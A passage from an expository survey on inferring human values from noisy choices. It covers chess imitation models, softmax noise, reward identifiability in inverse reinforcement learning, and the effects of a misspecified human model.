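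Monroe and colleagues find that match rates for weaker players level off at around 50 per cent, even with larger networks. They attribute this to inconsistent play and suspect that the models are close to a limit. Tang and colleagues also note that the same player may choose differently in the same position, but neither study measures how often this happens. Match rates could also level off because the models lack information they need, such as what the player was looking at or had studied that week.

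### When the true values help

A researcher can also run the test in reverse, starting from an imitation model and checking whether adding the true values improves its predictions. If it does, people track those values more closely than the model had learned.

Carlson did this by giving a second network Maia-3's 16 most likely moves together with Stockfish's scores for them. He trained two versions on the same data, one with the scores and one without, to isolate their effect. The scores reduced the prediction error by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. The gain was largest when the move Maia-3 ranked first had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. With a larger version that was also given the player's identity, the match rate for players above 3000 rose from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent.

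The very best players therefore seem closer to noisy optimal play than Maia-3 predicts. This is uncertain, because the group above 3000 contains only 105 people and Maia-3 was trained on few games at that level. But extra training without the engine's scores improved the forecast by only about half a per cent, so the shortage of games explains little of the gain from adding the scores. Carlson mostly did not supply engine scores for players below 2800, so the chess results don't show whether the scores would help there.

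His results for the board game Go cover a wider range of skill. An engine's analysis improved the forecast for professionals by about 2 per cent, but for strong amateurs it added nothing to a good model of how amateurs play. It helped about as much for professionals in 2014 and 2015, before most of them could have studied with superhuman programs, as for those in 2025. The professionals were therefore probably not just repeating moves they had memorised from an engine.

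### Overlooking a threat or failing to act on it

Even a predictable mistake can have more than one cause. A beginner who leaves a knight under attack may not have seen the attack, or may have seen it and preferred another move. The move played is the same in both cases, so an imitation model can reproduce the mistake without reproducing its cause. Jiao and colleagues examined this problem inside Maia-2.

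They first checked whether the network still represents threats and other features when it is imitating weak players. For each of the 172 features, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the network's internal numbers. Average accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly changed with the rating the network was imitating. The information was present even when the network predicted a move that didn't take it into account.

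They then retrained only the output layer, which turns 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each move. In the lowest skill band, below 1200, the network now picked the best move in 82.8 per cent of positions, up from 14.4 per cent. The figure was still 80.0 per cent when they trained the new layer only on the numbers that the network produces while imitating the strongest players. The low-skill settings therefore retain most of the information needed to choose well in these positions.

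The improvement was this large partly because of the study's design. The researchers used only positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest settings. They also trained a separate output layer for each of 71 features and tested it on positions where that feature mattered. On positions where other features mattered instead, the retrained layers did worse than the original in all but the lowest skill band.

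The experiment tested a model of players, not the players themselves. Maia-2 uses the same network to imitate beginners and experts, so it makes sense for the network to detect threats in every position and then disregard some of them when imitating a beginner. Beginners don't have to imitate other skill levels, and many of them probably do not notice the threat at all. The four-in-a-row model of van Opheusden and colleagues likewise treated many errors as overlooked patterns. Jiao and colleagues' result does not help decide whether people overlook threats or detect and disregard them, but it does show that a model can predict errors without containing the limitation that causes them in people.

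### When pooling players removes their errors

If errors are independent, combining many players' choices should cancel them. Suppose each player has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one of two moves. A majority vote of 11 players is wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about once in 80,000 votes. But if everyone makes the same mistake in the same three positions out of ten, the vote is wrong in those three positions, however large the group.

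An imitation model trained on many players learns how often they choose each move in a type of position. It can act as a vote of this kind by always playing the most frequent move, which avoids mistakes that only a minority makes. If it instead picks moves at random with those frequencies, it plays roughly like an average member of the group.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained one network on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. When the networks nearly always played their most probable move, both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The advantage disappeared when they sampled moves from their predicted probabilities. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay the players it learned from. The researchers suggest that these players' errors were less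 varied.

The improvement shows that the majority does not share many of the weak players' errors, but those errors need not be random. If a hundred players each always misplay three positions out of ten, with a different three for each player, about 30 of them will choose the wrong move in any one position. The vote removes these mistakes just as it would remove random ones, so pooling can't distinguish random errors from repeated errors that differ between players.

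A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, distinguishes this cancelling of errors from a second way to improve on a group. If people are good at different things, a model may learn which of them to follow in each situation. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) illustrates the difference with two chess programs of similar strength, one of them Maia. Against the same opponent, the programs scored 40 and 35 per cent, and choosing between them at random gave a score in between. A third network, trained to choose which program to follow in each position, raised the score to 54 per cent. The gain was possible because the two programs were weak in different, predictable positions. The benefit disappeared when Maia was paired with a much stronger program.

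Neither method helps with a mistake that nearly everybody makes. In the positions that Jiao and colleagues collected, Maia-2 predicts that the weakest players' most likely move is the blunder. A model that always played those players' most common move would blunder every time, while one that sampled from their choices would sometimes avoid the mistake.

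## Can values be recovered from play if the noise model is correct?

The chess studies suggest that real players do not follow the softmax rule exactly. But suppose someone did, and an observer could watch as many of their choices as necessary. Even in this case, the most favourable for working out what a person wants, the choices would show only how the actions in each situation compare with one another. Inferring the rewards from those comparisons would require further assumptions.

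### Why errors are informative

A player who never errs gives little away. If White always plays the mating move, the observer learns that it is the best move but not whether the attacking move is nearly as good or hopeless. A softmax player's errors do show this, because larger errors are rarer. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum in the softmax formula. Taking logarithms, and writing π(a) for the probability of action a, gives

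log[π(a)/π(b)] = β[Q(a) − Q(b)].

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a against b. If a player takes the better of two moves 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are log(73/27) = 0.99. At β = 5, the better move is therefore worth 0.2 more than the other. This reverses the earlier calculation, which estimated β from a known gap.

Values are hard to recover when play is either very noisy or almost noise-free. If an observer sees 100 choices between two moves whose values differ by 0.2, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 at β = 1, as large as the gap itself, and about 0.03 at β = 10. At β = 50, the observer will almost certainly see no errors and can conclude only that the gap is not tiny.

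### Precision and scale

The log-odds depend only on β multiplied by the gap, so a split of 73 to 27 fits a gap of 0.2 at β = 5 and a gap of 0.1 at β = 10 equally well. The observer cannot tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake, however many choices the player makes.

Ratios of gaps do not have this problem, as long as β is the same in both situations. If the player splits 73 to 27 in one position and 88 to 12 in another, the second gap is twice the first, whatever β is. Such ratios are enough to work out trade-offs, such as how many extra minutes a commuter would travel to avoid changing trains, but not to compare how much two people care about the same thing.

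Researchers often set β to 1, which measures rewards in units of the person's noise. A bonus of known size provides a better unit. Suppose adding a bonus of 0.1 to the worse move changes the split from 73–27 to 62–38. The log-odds fall from 0.99 to 0.49, and dividing this drop of 0.5 by the bonus gives a β of 5. This works only if the player values the bonus at face value.

### Many rewards for one policy

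A move can be attractive because it pays off at once or because it leads somewhere good. To separate the two, researchers need an equation that connects action values to rewards. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a reward loses in value for each step that the person has to wait. For a softmax player, the standard choice is the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′), and V(s) = (1/β) log[sum over b of exp(βQ(s, b))].

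Here r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. As β grows, V(s) approaches the largest Q(s, b), which gives the ordinary value function from the first section. Symbols differ between fields, and Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and σ for the noise scale, which is 1/β here.

In a simple example, a video game player starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a prize worth 0.5 to her, and the right door leads to one worth 0.7. The doors themselves have no value to her, and the game ends when she collects a prize. If β is 5 and there is no discounting, she takes the right door 73 per cent of the time. The table shows her true reward and three others that produce the same behaviour.

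| | True reward | Half moved to the doors | All moved to the doors | Log of the policy, divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.26 |
| Right door | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.06 |
| Small prize | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Large prize | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes right door | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Takes right door after a swap | 27% | 50% | 73% | 73% |

All four belong to one family. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward to

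r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(s′).

This change is called *potential shaping*. It works like a loan, in which the player receives an amount on one move and pays it back on the next. To see that it leaves behaviour alone, suppose that it raises the value of every situation by Φ. The new action value is then

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(s′) + γ × expected [V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

Every action in a situation gains the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The value of the situation also rises by Φ(s), as assumed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that this is the only ambiguity left once the discount factor, the noise scale and the rules of the environment are known.

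The last column of the table comes from choosing Φ(s) = −V(s). The shaped reward is then Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals (1/β) log π(a). Anyone who can predict the player's choices therefore has a reward that fits those choices perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bases a practical method on this, since estimating π is an ordinary prediction problem.

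The same method works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including one produced by bad habits. So a perfect fit in a single environment is not evidence that the person is a noisy optimiser, unless the researcher restricted the rewards beforehand.

The four rewards lead to different predictions once the environment changes. Suppose the game's designer swaps the corridors, so that the left door now leads to the large prize. The real player, once she knows about the swap, follows the prize and takes the right door only 27 per cent of the time. If she liked the doors themselves, she would keep taking the right one 73 per cent of the time. The original recordings give no reason to prefer either forecast.

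Some questions have the same answer under every reward in the family. In the original game, going right is worth 0.2 more than going left under all four rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that the difference in value between any two policies does not depend on the choice of Φ, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed. A coach could therefore advise this player without knowing what she likes about the right door. The predicted effect of a known bonus is also the same across the family. If the designer adds 0.3 to the small prize, every column gives a 62 per cent chance that she takes the left door.

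### Assumptions that settle the reward

Economists commonly solve this problem by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each situation, called the *anchor action*, a₀. Kang proves in three steps that these known rewards determine all the others.

1. Use the log-odds to find how much better or worse each action is than the anchor.
2. Find the value of every situation by solving V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ × (expected V(s′) after a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀). Apart from V, every term is known or observable. The last term is large when the person rarely takes the anchor, which means that the other actions are much better.
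3. Add (1/β) log π(a) to V(s) to get Q(s, a), then subtract γ × expected V(s′) to get the reward.

Suppose the player in the video game can also leave a prize behind, and that doing so is worth 0. If she leaves the small prize 7.6 per cent of the time, that room has a value of −log(0.076)/5 ≈ 0.52, and collecting the prize is worth 0.5. If she leaves the large prize 2.9 per cent of the time, the other room has a value of about 0.71, and collecting its prize is worth 0.7. The difference in value between the rooms predicts that she will take the right door 72 per cent of the time. If she does, she must like the two doors equally.

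Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which giving up on the story is the anchor, with a reward of zero.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which choices the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor leads to wrong rewards and possibly wrong forecasts. Both are right, and the problem is serious because the model fits equally well with any anchor, so researchers cannot detect a wrong one from the data. For example, if the player hates walking away from a prize, the method will count part of that dislike as value of the prize.

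The known quantity can be the reward of a single action or an average over actions, such as the average outcome of standard care in a medical data set.

Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on where the person is, not on what they do there. In the video game, this would force the two doors to have the same reward and rule out the other three columns of the table. Justin Fu and colleagues used this assumption in a 2018 method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust report that a simulated four-legged ant trained with this method learned to crawl after the researchers disabled two of its legs, while one trained by an imitation method failed completely. But Kang shows that the method's guarantee also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes, enough overlap in where they lead, and training that reaches an exact solution. The assumption is also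 strong for human play, because people's rewards often depend on what they do.

The remaining option is to watch the same person in more than one environment. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if the effects of actions differ enough between the two environments. In the video game, if the player took the right door 27 per cent of the time after the swap, that would rule out the other three rewards in the table.

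Even with the swap, the player's choices would not show how a prize compares with nothing. She always gets exactly one of the two prizes, so raising both by the same amount changes no choice in either version of the game. Her choices would show this if the left door led straight out of the game. Recovering values therefore depends on which features of the environment change, and it requires the person's rewards to stay the same throughout. Constant rewards are plausible when the corridors change, but less so when a person changes job or country.

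### Three ways to estimate rewards

Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as travel time and distance, and estimate the weights. This often removes the shaping ambiguity too, because most shaped rewards can't be written in terms of those features. For example, if prize size is the only feature in the video game, the estimated reward can't include any value for the doors. If the list of features is wrong, the answers will still be wrong.

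Rust's *nested fixed-point algorithm* puts one calculation inside another.

1. Guess the weights.
2. Start with any action values and put them into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation to get new ones. Repeat until they stop changing.
3. Use the softmax rule to calculate the likelihood of the observed choices.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the likelihood, and return to step 2.

Each repetition in step 2 multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes up to 44 repetitions at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, although faster methods exist. The algorithm has to do this for every new guess at the weights. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features, and six features with ten levels each give a million.

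V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's *two-step method* (1993) avoids most of the computation by estimating the person's future choices from the data instead of recalculating them for each guess at the person's values.

1. Estimate from the data how often people take each action in each situation, and where each action leads.
2. For each action, use these estimates to calculate how much of each feature the person can expect to accumulate afterwards. Also calculate a correction for the hidden pay-offs of future choices, which average −(1/β) log π(a) for an action that the person chooses.
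3. Find the weights that best explain the choices, treating the feature totals and the correction as given.

However, errors in the first step carry over to the last. If an action never appears in 20 visits to a situation, its estimated probability is zero and the correction is infinite. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002) reduced this problem by using the fitted model to recalculate the choice probabilities and then repeating the estimation. Rawat and Rust note that if the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as Rust's algorithm applied to the choices.

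Many policies accumulate the same average amount of each feature as the person does. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and extended in 2010, picks the most random of these policies so that it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

1. Add up the features in the person's recorded play.
2. Guess the weights and solve the soft Bellman equation to get a policy.
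3. Calculate the feature totals that this policy would produce on average.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the person accumulates more of than the policy does, lower the weight of any that they accumulate less of, and return to step 2.

The weights that make the totals match also make the observed choices most probable. Kang proves that the underlying model is Rust's with the noise scale set to 1.

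These methods can work at very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's team correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of held-out routes taken by taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They also describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Both results concern prediction and recommendation on existing roads, where the choice of Φ matters least, so they are not evidence that the recovered rewards are the drivers' real ones.

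### Do these methods assume that people foresee their own errors?

All three methods assume that people know their future choices will vary, but they treat this variation as an advantage, through hidden pay-offs or an entropy bonus, rather than as mistakes.

With β = 5, the soft value of the chess position from the first section is therefore 1.08. The value is 1.0 for a player who expects to choose perfectly from then on, and 0.92 for one who expects to make softmax errors and gains nothing from them.

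Now suppose this player can choose between entering the position and accepting a guaranteed 0.95. With the same β, she enters 65 per cent of the time if she uses the soft value, 56 per cent if she expects perfect play and 46 per cent if she expects mistakes. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these valuations will misread her choice as a liking or dislike for this kind of position.

Rawat and Rust point out that Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method (2007) uses the middle version, in which people make errors now but plan as if they never will again. Hotz and Miller's method could represent someone who foresees real mistakes if the researcher left out the correction for hidden pay-offs. Modelling chess players this way seems closer to the truth than the standard version, because they may sensibly avoid a sacrifice they could misplay.

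### Recovering pay-offs in games

When there is another player, a person's choices also depend on what that player does. The simplest case is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds after seeing it. Security agencies use these models to plan patrols against attackers who can watch the guards.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, studied whether the leader can learn the follower's pay-offs. Earlier research had found that if the follower always gives the best response, the number of trials needed to learn the leader's best policy can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Wu and colleagues show that the problem is much easier if the follower uses the softmax rule. The table gives one of their examples, with the leader's pay-off first.

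| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfect follower always plays B, so the leader should play 2 and will never learn how close A is to B. A softmax follower with a precision of 8 plays A about 31 per cent of the time, and the leader can infer from this that A is worth only 0.1 less than B to the follower. This small gap matters a lot to her, because playing 1 against this follower earns her about 32 on average, while playing 2 loses about 30.

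In general, the leader can play each of her actions in turn and record how often the follower chooses each response. The log-odds of those responses give the differences between the follower's pay-offs in that row of the table. If she could observe the exact probabilities, one policy per leader action would be enough, however many actions the follower has. But adding the same amount to all of the follower's pay-offs in a row does not change his behaviour, so the leader can't learn which of her own actions he would prefer. This matters if she wants to help him, but not if she only wants to predict his responses.

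In practice, the leader sees the follower's individual choices rather than their probabilities. The number of responses she needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions she has, and she needs more when the follower takes some actions very rarely. Wu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that learning becomes harder as the follower approaches perfect play. Some of these simulations used ten million responses, and none used human data, so the method may still be impractical with real people.

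They also assume that the leader knows the follower's precision, λ. Goeree and Holt's matching pennies experiment, where the true pay-offs are known, shows how much an inferred pay-off can depend on λ. Suppose an observer knew every pay-off except Row's prize for Top-Left, X. Row players chose Top 96 per cent of the time and column players chose Left 16 per cent of the time, so the log-odds equation is log(96/4) = λ(0.16X − 40). With λ = 0.28, the inferred X is about 320 cents, the true prize. With λ = 0.05, which predicted the column players' choices fairly well, it is about 650 cents.

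Often an observer can watch only one fixed pair of policies, which may not be enough to recover the players' values. Suppose a ranger divides her days evenly between the north and south of a park, and a poacher also visits each half equally often. He may not care where she is, so that every trip is worth 0.5 to him, or he may care a great deal, so that a trip is worth 1 if he avoids her and 0 if he meets her. In both cases each half of the park is worth 0.5 to him on average, so he behaves the same way. But if the ranger moves permanently to the north, a poacher with β = 5 who cares will go south 99 per cent of the time, while one who doesn't will still divide his trips evenly.

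Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games this prevents the leader from reliably finding a policy close to her best, however much data she has from a fixed pair of policies. They propose that the leader experiment instead. After a warm-up period, she estimates the follower's reward, chooses the policy whose response should reduce her remaining uncertainty the most, observes one response and updates the estimate. Her expected loss from not knowing the true reward then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

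The leader needs to recover only the parts of the follower's reward that affect her own decision. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or outperformed the alternatives. But the version with theoretical guarantees needs a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the follower's precision, because a nearly perfect follower seldom makes an informative error. Bergerault and colleagues also assume that the follower responds to each policy without trying to influence later ones. A poacher who realised that the rangers were experimenting could mislead them by avoiding his favourite area until they stopped guarding it.

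## What happens to the recovered values if the noise model is wrong?

Even with the correct noise model, an observer cannot fully recover a person's reward from their choices. A *misspecified model*, whose assumptions do not match the process that produced the data, is riskier because it can make the observer certain of something false.

Suppose a walker sets out from the same corner every evening. A café worth 2 to her is two steps away, and a restaurant worth 10 is six steps away in the other direction. She plans only four steps ahead, so she never considers the restaurant and always goes to the café. An observer knows the café's value to her and wants to infer the restaurant's. He assumes she follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and no discounting.

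| Restaurant's value | Chance of choosing the café once | Chance of choosing it ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 2 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 0 | 88% | 0.28 |

After ten evenings, he is practically certain that the restaurant is not worth 10. Each further visit to the café strengthens this wrong conclusion, multiplying the odds of "worth nothing" against "worth 10" by about 2,600. Fitting β would not correct the error, because under the softmax rule an option that someone chooses every time is almost certainly the better one, whatever the value of β.

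An observer who knew that she plans four steps ahead would learn nothing about the restaurant from these choices. To learn anything, he would have to watch her start from somewhere else. If she starts four steps from each place, she goes to the restaurant every time. Seeing this, the softmax observer could also notice that something is wrong, because his model, without discounting, predicts the same mix of choices from both starting points. But if he pooled ten evenings from each starting point, his best estimate would be that the restaurant is worth 2, the same as the café.

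### When a bias helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this problem with simulated people because nobody has an independent record of what real people value. They took the equation that defines the value function and changed one part of it at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random errors, as in the softmax rule |
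| Chances of each outcome | Optimism, pessimism or a false sense of control over chance events |
| Size of each reward | Losses count for more than gains |
| Adding up rewards | Only the best moment counts |
| Weight on the future | Short-sightedness, in three versions |

These simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, a small grid with holes to avoid, and a driving simulation. An observer watched each person act and used Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the reward. The score was the log of the probability the observer assigned to the true reward.

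When the observer knew the bias, it often helped him infer the reward. In the random environments, every type of bias except the one about losses had at least one strength at which behaviour revealed more about the reward than optimal play did. The driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars, however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. There were four possible rewards, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. The observer typically gave it 50 per cent after watching the three-step driver and 25 per cent after watching the seven-step driver.

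This result shows that biases can be informative, but it is weak evidence that people's actual biases are. Chan and colleagues compared optimal play with the best-performing strength of each bias, which they picked after seeing the results. Optimal play is also an easy standard to beat because it contains no informative errors. And a bias can hide a value completely, as the walker's bias does in the restaurant example.

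Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume the softmax rule with β = 10 for everyone. The loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences between biases, and the observer sometimes ended up further from the truth than if he had ignored the behaviour. Similarly, if the walker's observer starts out thinking the restaurant is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, a single visit to the café cuts the probability he gives to the truth from 50 per cent to 0.04 per cent. A lower β would have made him less confident in the wrong answer, but only by making him learn less from everybody.

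The observer did not need an exact model. In many cases, he did better than with softmax if he assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength. He also did better if he mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, such as a fixed planning limit for a steep discount on the future. But how accurate the model had to be depended on the situation. An observer who thought the walker planned five steps ahead would make no mistake about the restaurant, while one who thought she planned six would make the same mistake as the softmax observer.

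### Which errors are harmless?

Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* exactly which departures from the softmax rule leave the conclusions drawn from it valid. These departures vary with what the observer needs to know.

An observer who only needs to know which policies are optimal can safely use the softmax rule if, in every situation, the person's most likely action is the best one and every action has some chance of being chosen. The probabilities need not follow the exponential formula. Suppose the chess player from the first section finds the mate 69 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three moves at random. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 5 correctly infers that the mate is best. But if he sets its value at 1, he infers a value of 0.62 for each of the other three moves, when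 their true values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Because the inferred values are equal, they would not help him choose between the attack and the draw.

Getting a constant β wrong is the only mistake that still lets the observer rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, because it rescales all the values by the same factor. If β varies from one situation to another, as the evidence on difficult games suggests, the ranking can be wrong, although the same action still looks best in each situation.

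Among the standard models, the softmax rule is the most robust to misspecification. The version with an entropy bonus is less robust, since someone who values variety for its own sake may most often take an action that is not the best. A model of pure optimal play is not robust to any misspecification.

Requiring the best action to be the most likely one rules out the biases that matter most here. The walker violates this condition at her usual starting point, and Boris violates it in his three bad positions. Weak chess players violate it wherever their most common move is a blunder, which Jiao and colleagues' network predicts is the case in many positions.

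A wrong assumption about discounting can also distort the recovered values, even if the person follows the softmax rule perfectly. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a prize worth 6 that is one step away, a prize worth 10 that is six steps away, and staying put, which is worth 0. After discounting, the two prizes are worth 5.4 and 5.3 to her when she chooses. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers from her choices that the prizes themselves are worth about 5.5 and 5.6. If she then chooses between the same prizes with both one step away and β = 1, the observer expects her to pick the larger one 55 per cent of the time, but she actually picks it 97 per cent of the time.

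Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model can guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. This is a serious problem in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

### Does a nearly correct model give nearly correct values?

Guaranteeing exactly the right policies is a demanding standard, and no model of people will ever be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) therefore asked, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, whether the error in the recovered reward shrinks as the model of the person improves. They measured the model's error by the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

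Their first result is discouraging. When actions can vary continuously, any set of recorded actions could have come from a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. One unknown quantity determines whether low or high numbers earn more, and the only recorded choice is 1. The observer infers that high numbers earn more. But the person may prefer low numbers and have an odd attraction to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the person picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is nearly perfect on average even though the one recorded choice was an exception.

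The construction requires the person's quirk to coincide with the recorded data, which is why Hong and colleagues doubt that it matters in practice. Their second result rules it out with two assumptions. One reward must fit the person's behaviour better than any other, and the logarithm of each action's probability must bend downward everywhere as the reward changes, with a curvature of at least c. Then, on average over possible data sets,

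squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model.

Halving the model's error halves the largest possible squared error in the reward. The curvature assumption roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an exception, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between.

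The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For a softmax choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either option. It is 0.25 at an even split but about 0.0003 when the options differ by 8, as the café and the restaurant do. If the observer has to allow for gaps that large, the guarantee permits a squared error of about 60 for a model error of 0.01. The guarantee does not apply to the walker, because her choices from the usual corner would be the same whatever the restaurant was worth, so no single value fits them best.

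Hong and colleagues got more favourable results in their experiments. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the model's error. They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad whose location the observer has to infer. They also recorded ten people playing a version of this game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained an imitation model on the recordings and treated it as the true player. They then blended it in different proportions with a near-optimal player to create a series of increasingly accurate models. The inferred location of the pad improved with each increase in the model's accuracy.

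This test was fairly easy to pass, because each better model included more of the player's actual decision process. A researcher improving a theory of human play can't copy that process directly, and may fix one bias while leaving another that matters more. Each experiment also had only one unknown number in the reward, so there were few ways to go wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. They object that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one player prefers option A to option B by 0.001 and another prefers B to A by the same amount. At β = 5, they choose A 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies can make one player look like the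 other. The resulting error in the reward is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, which ignores the overall size of the reward. They prove that such reversals are possible under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, however small the error in the observed policy.

The reversal hardly matters to someone who wants to help this player, because she loses only 0.001 if given the wrong option. It matters more if the observer rescales the inferred reward and treats a weak preference as a strong one.

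They also show that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor can produce a large error. Suppose entering a certain room costs 980 and pays 1,000 one step later. To a person with a discount factor of 0.98, the two payments cancel, so she behaves as if the room had no payments. At 0.99, the same payments are worth a net gain of 10. An observer who assumes 0.99 cannot discover the payments from her behavior, because she treats the room as neutral. With larger payments, a smaller difference in discount factors produces the same gain.

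These are worst cases, and most of them involve rewards that few people would propose. A researcher who assumes that only the café and the restaurant have value has already excluded rooms with huge offsetting rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Their theorems show that the softmax rule has no general guarantee, but not how often it fails. In the walker's case, it fails even though the list of possible rewards is short and correct.

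### Players who do not think about their opponents

Models of games with several players often misspecify the players who do not reason about anyone else. Most models assume these players choose at random, which would mean their choices contain no information about what they value. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) tested how much this assumption affects estimates of value.

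The researchers recruited people online to play 24 games, once each, for small cash bonuses. Each player had three actions to choose from and saw only their total pay-offs. Afterwards, the researchers split each total into units of an imaginary good, each worth a fixed amount, plus or minus a cash payment. They then withheld the value of a unit and used each model to estimate it from the players' choices. The researchers therefore knew the true value, which is rare in this field. The cash payments also fixed the scale of the pay-offs, like the bonus of known size in the previous section. Without them, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

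For the non-strategic players, Chui and colleagues replaced random choice with a mixture of simple rules. A player might favour the action with the highest possible pay-off, the best worst case, the largest total for both players or the most equal outcome, with softmax errors in each case. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Strategic players | Non-strategic players | True value 5 | True value 20 | True value 80 |
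|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Quantal response | None | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Quantal response | Random choice | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Quantal response | Simple rules | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with softmax errors | Random choice | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with softmax errors | Simple rules | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| None | Simple rules | 13% | 12% | 12% |

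Adding randomly choosing players to quantal response made its estimates far worse when the true value was low, probably because any choice that contradicted a wrong value could then be attributed to a random player. When the non-strategic players followed simple rules instead, the same choices counted as evidence about value. With those rules, it made little difference whether the strategic players followed quantal response or a cognitive hierarchy. Plain quantal response, which has no separate group of non-strategic players, was also fairly accurate, so a misspecified model does not always ruin the estimate.

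The experiment was favourable to all the models in some respects. The players never had to decide what a unit of the good was worth to them, and the models could correctly assume that it was worth the same to everyone. Chui and colleagues also reused one set of choices for every hidden value, so the consistent results for the simple rules are not independent confirmations.

### Assuming less about the person

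Another response to misspecification is to stop assuming a particular pattern of errors. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit, ε, on how much total reward each person loses compared with optimal play. They keep every reward that is consistent with this limit:

best possible total reward − the person's total reward ≤ ε.

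With several people, they keep only the rewards that satisfy everyone's limit. Adding a person can therefore narrow the set but never widen it.

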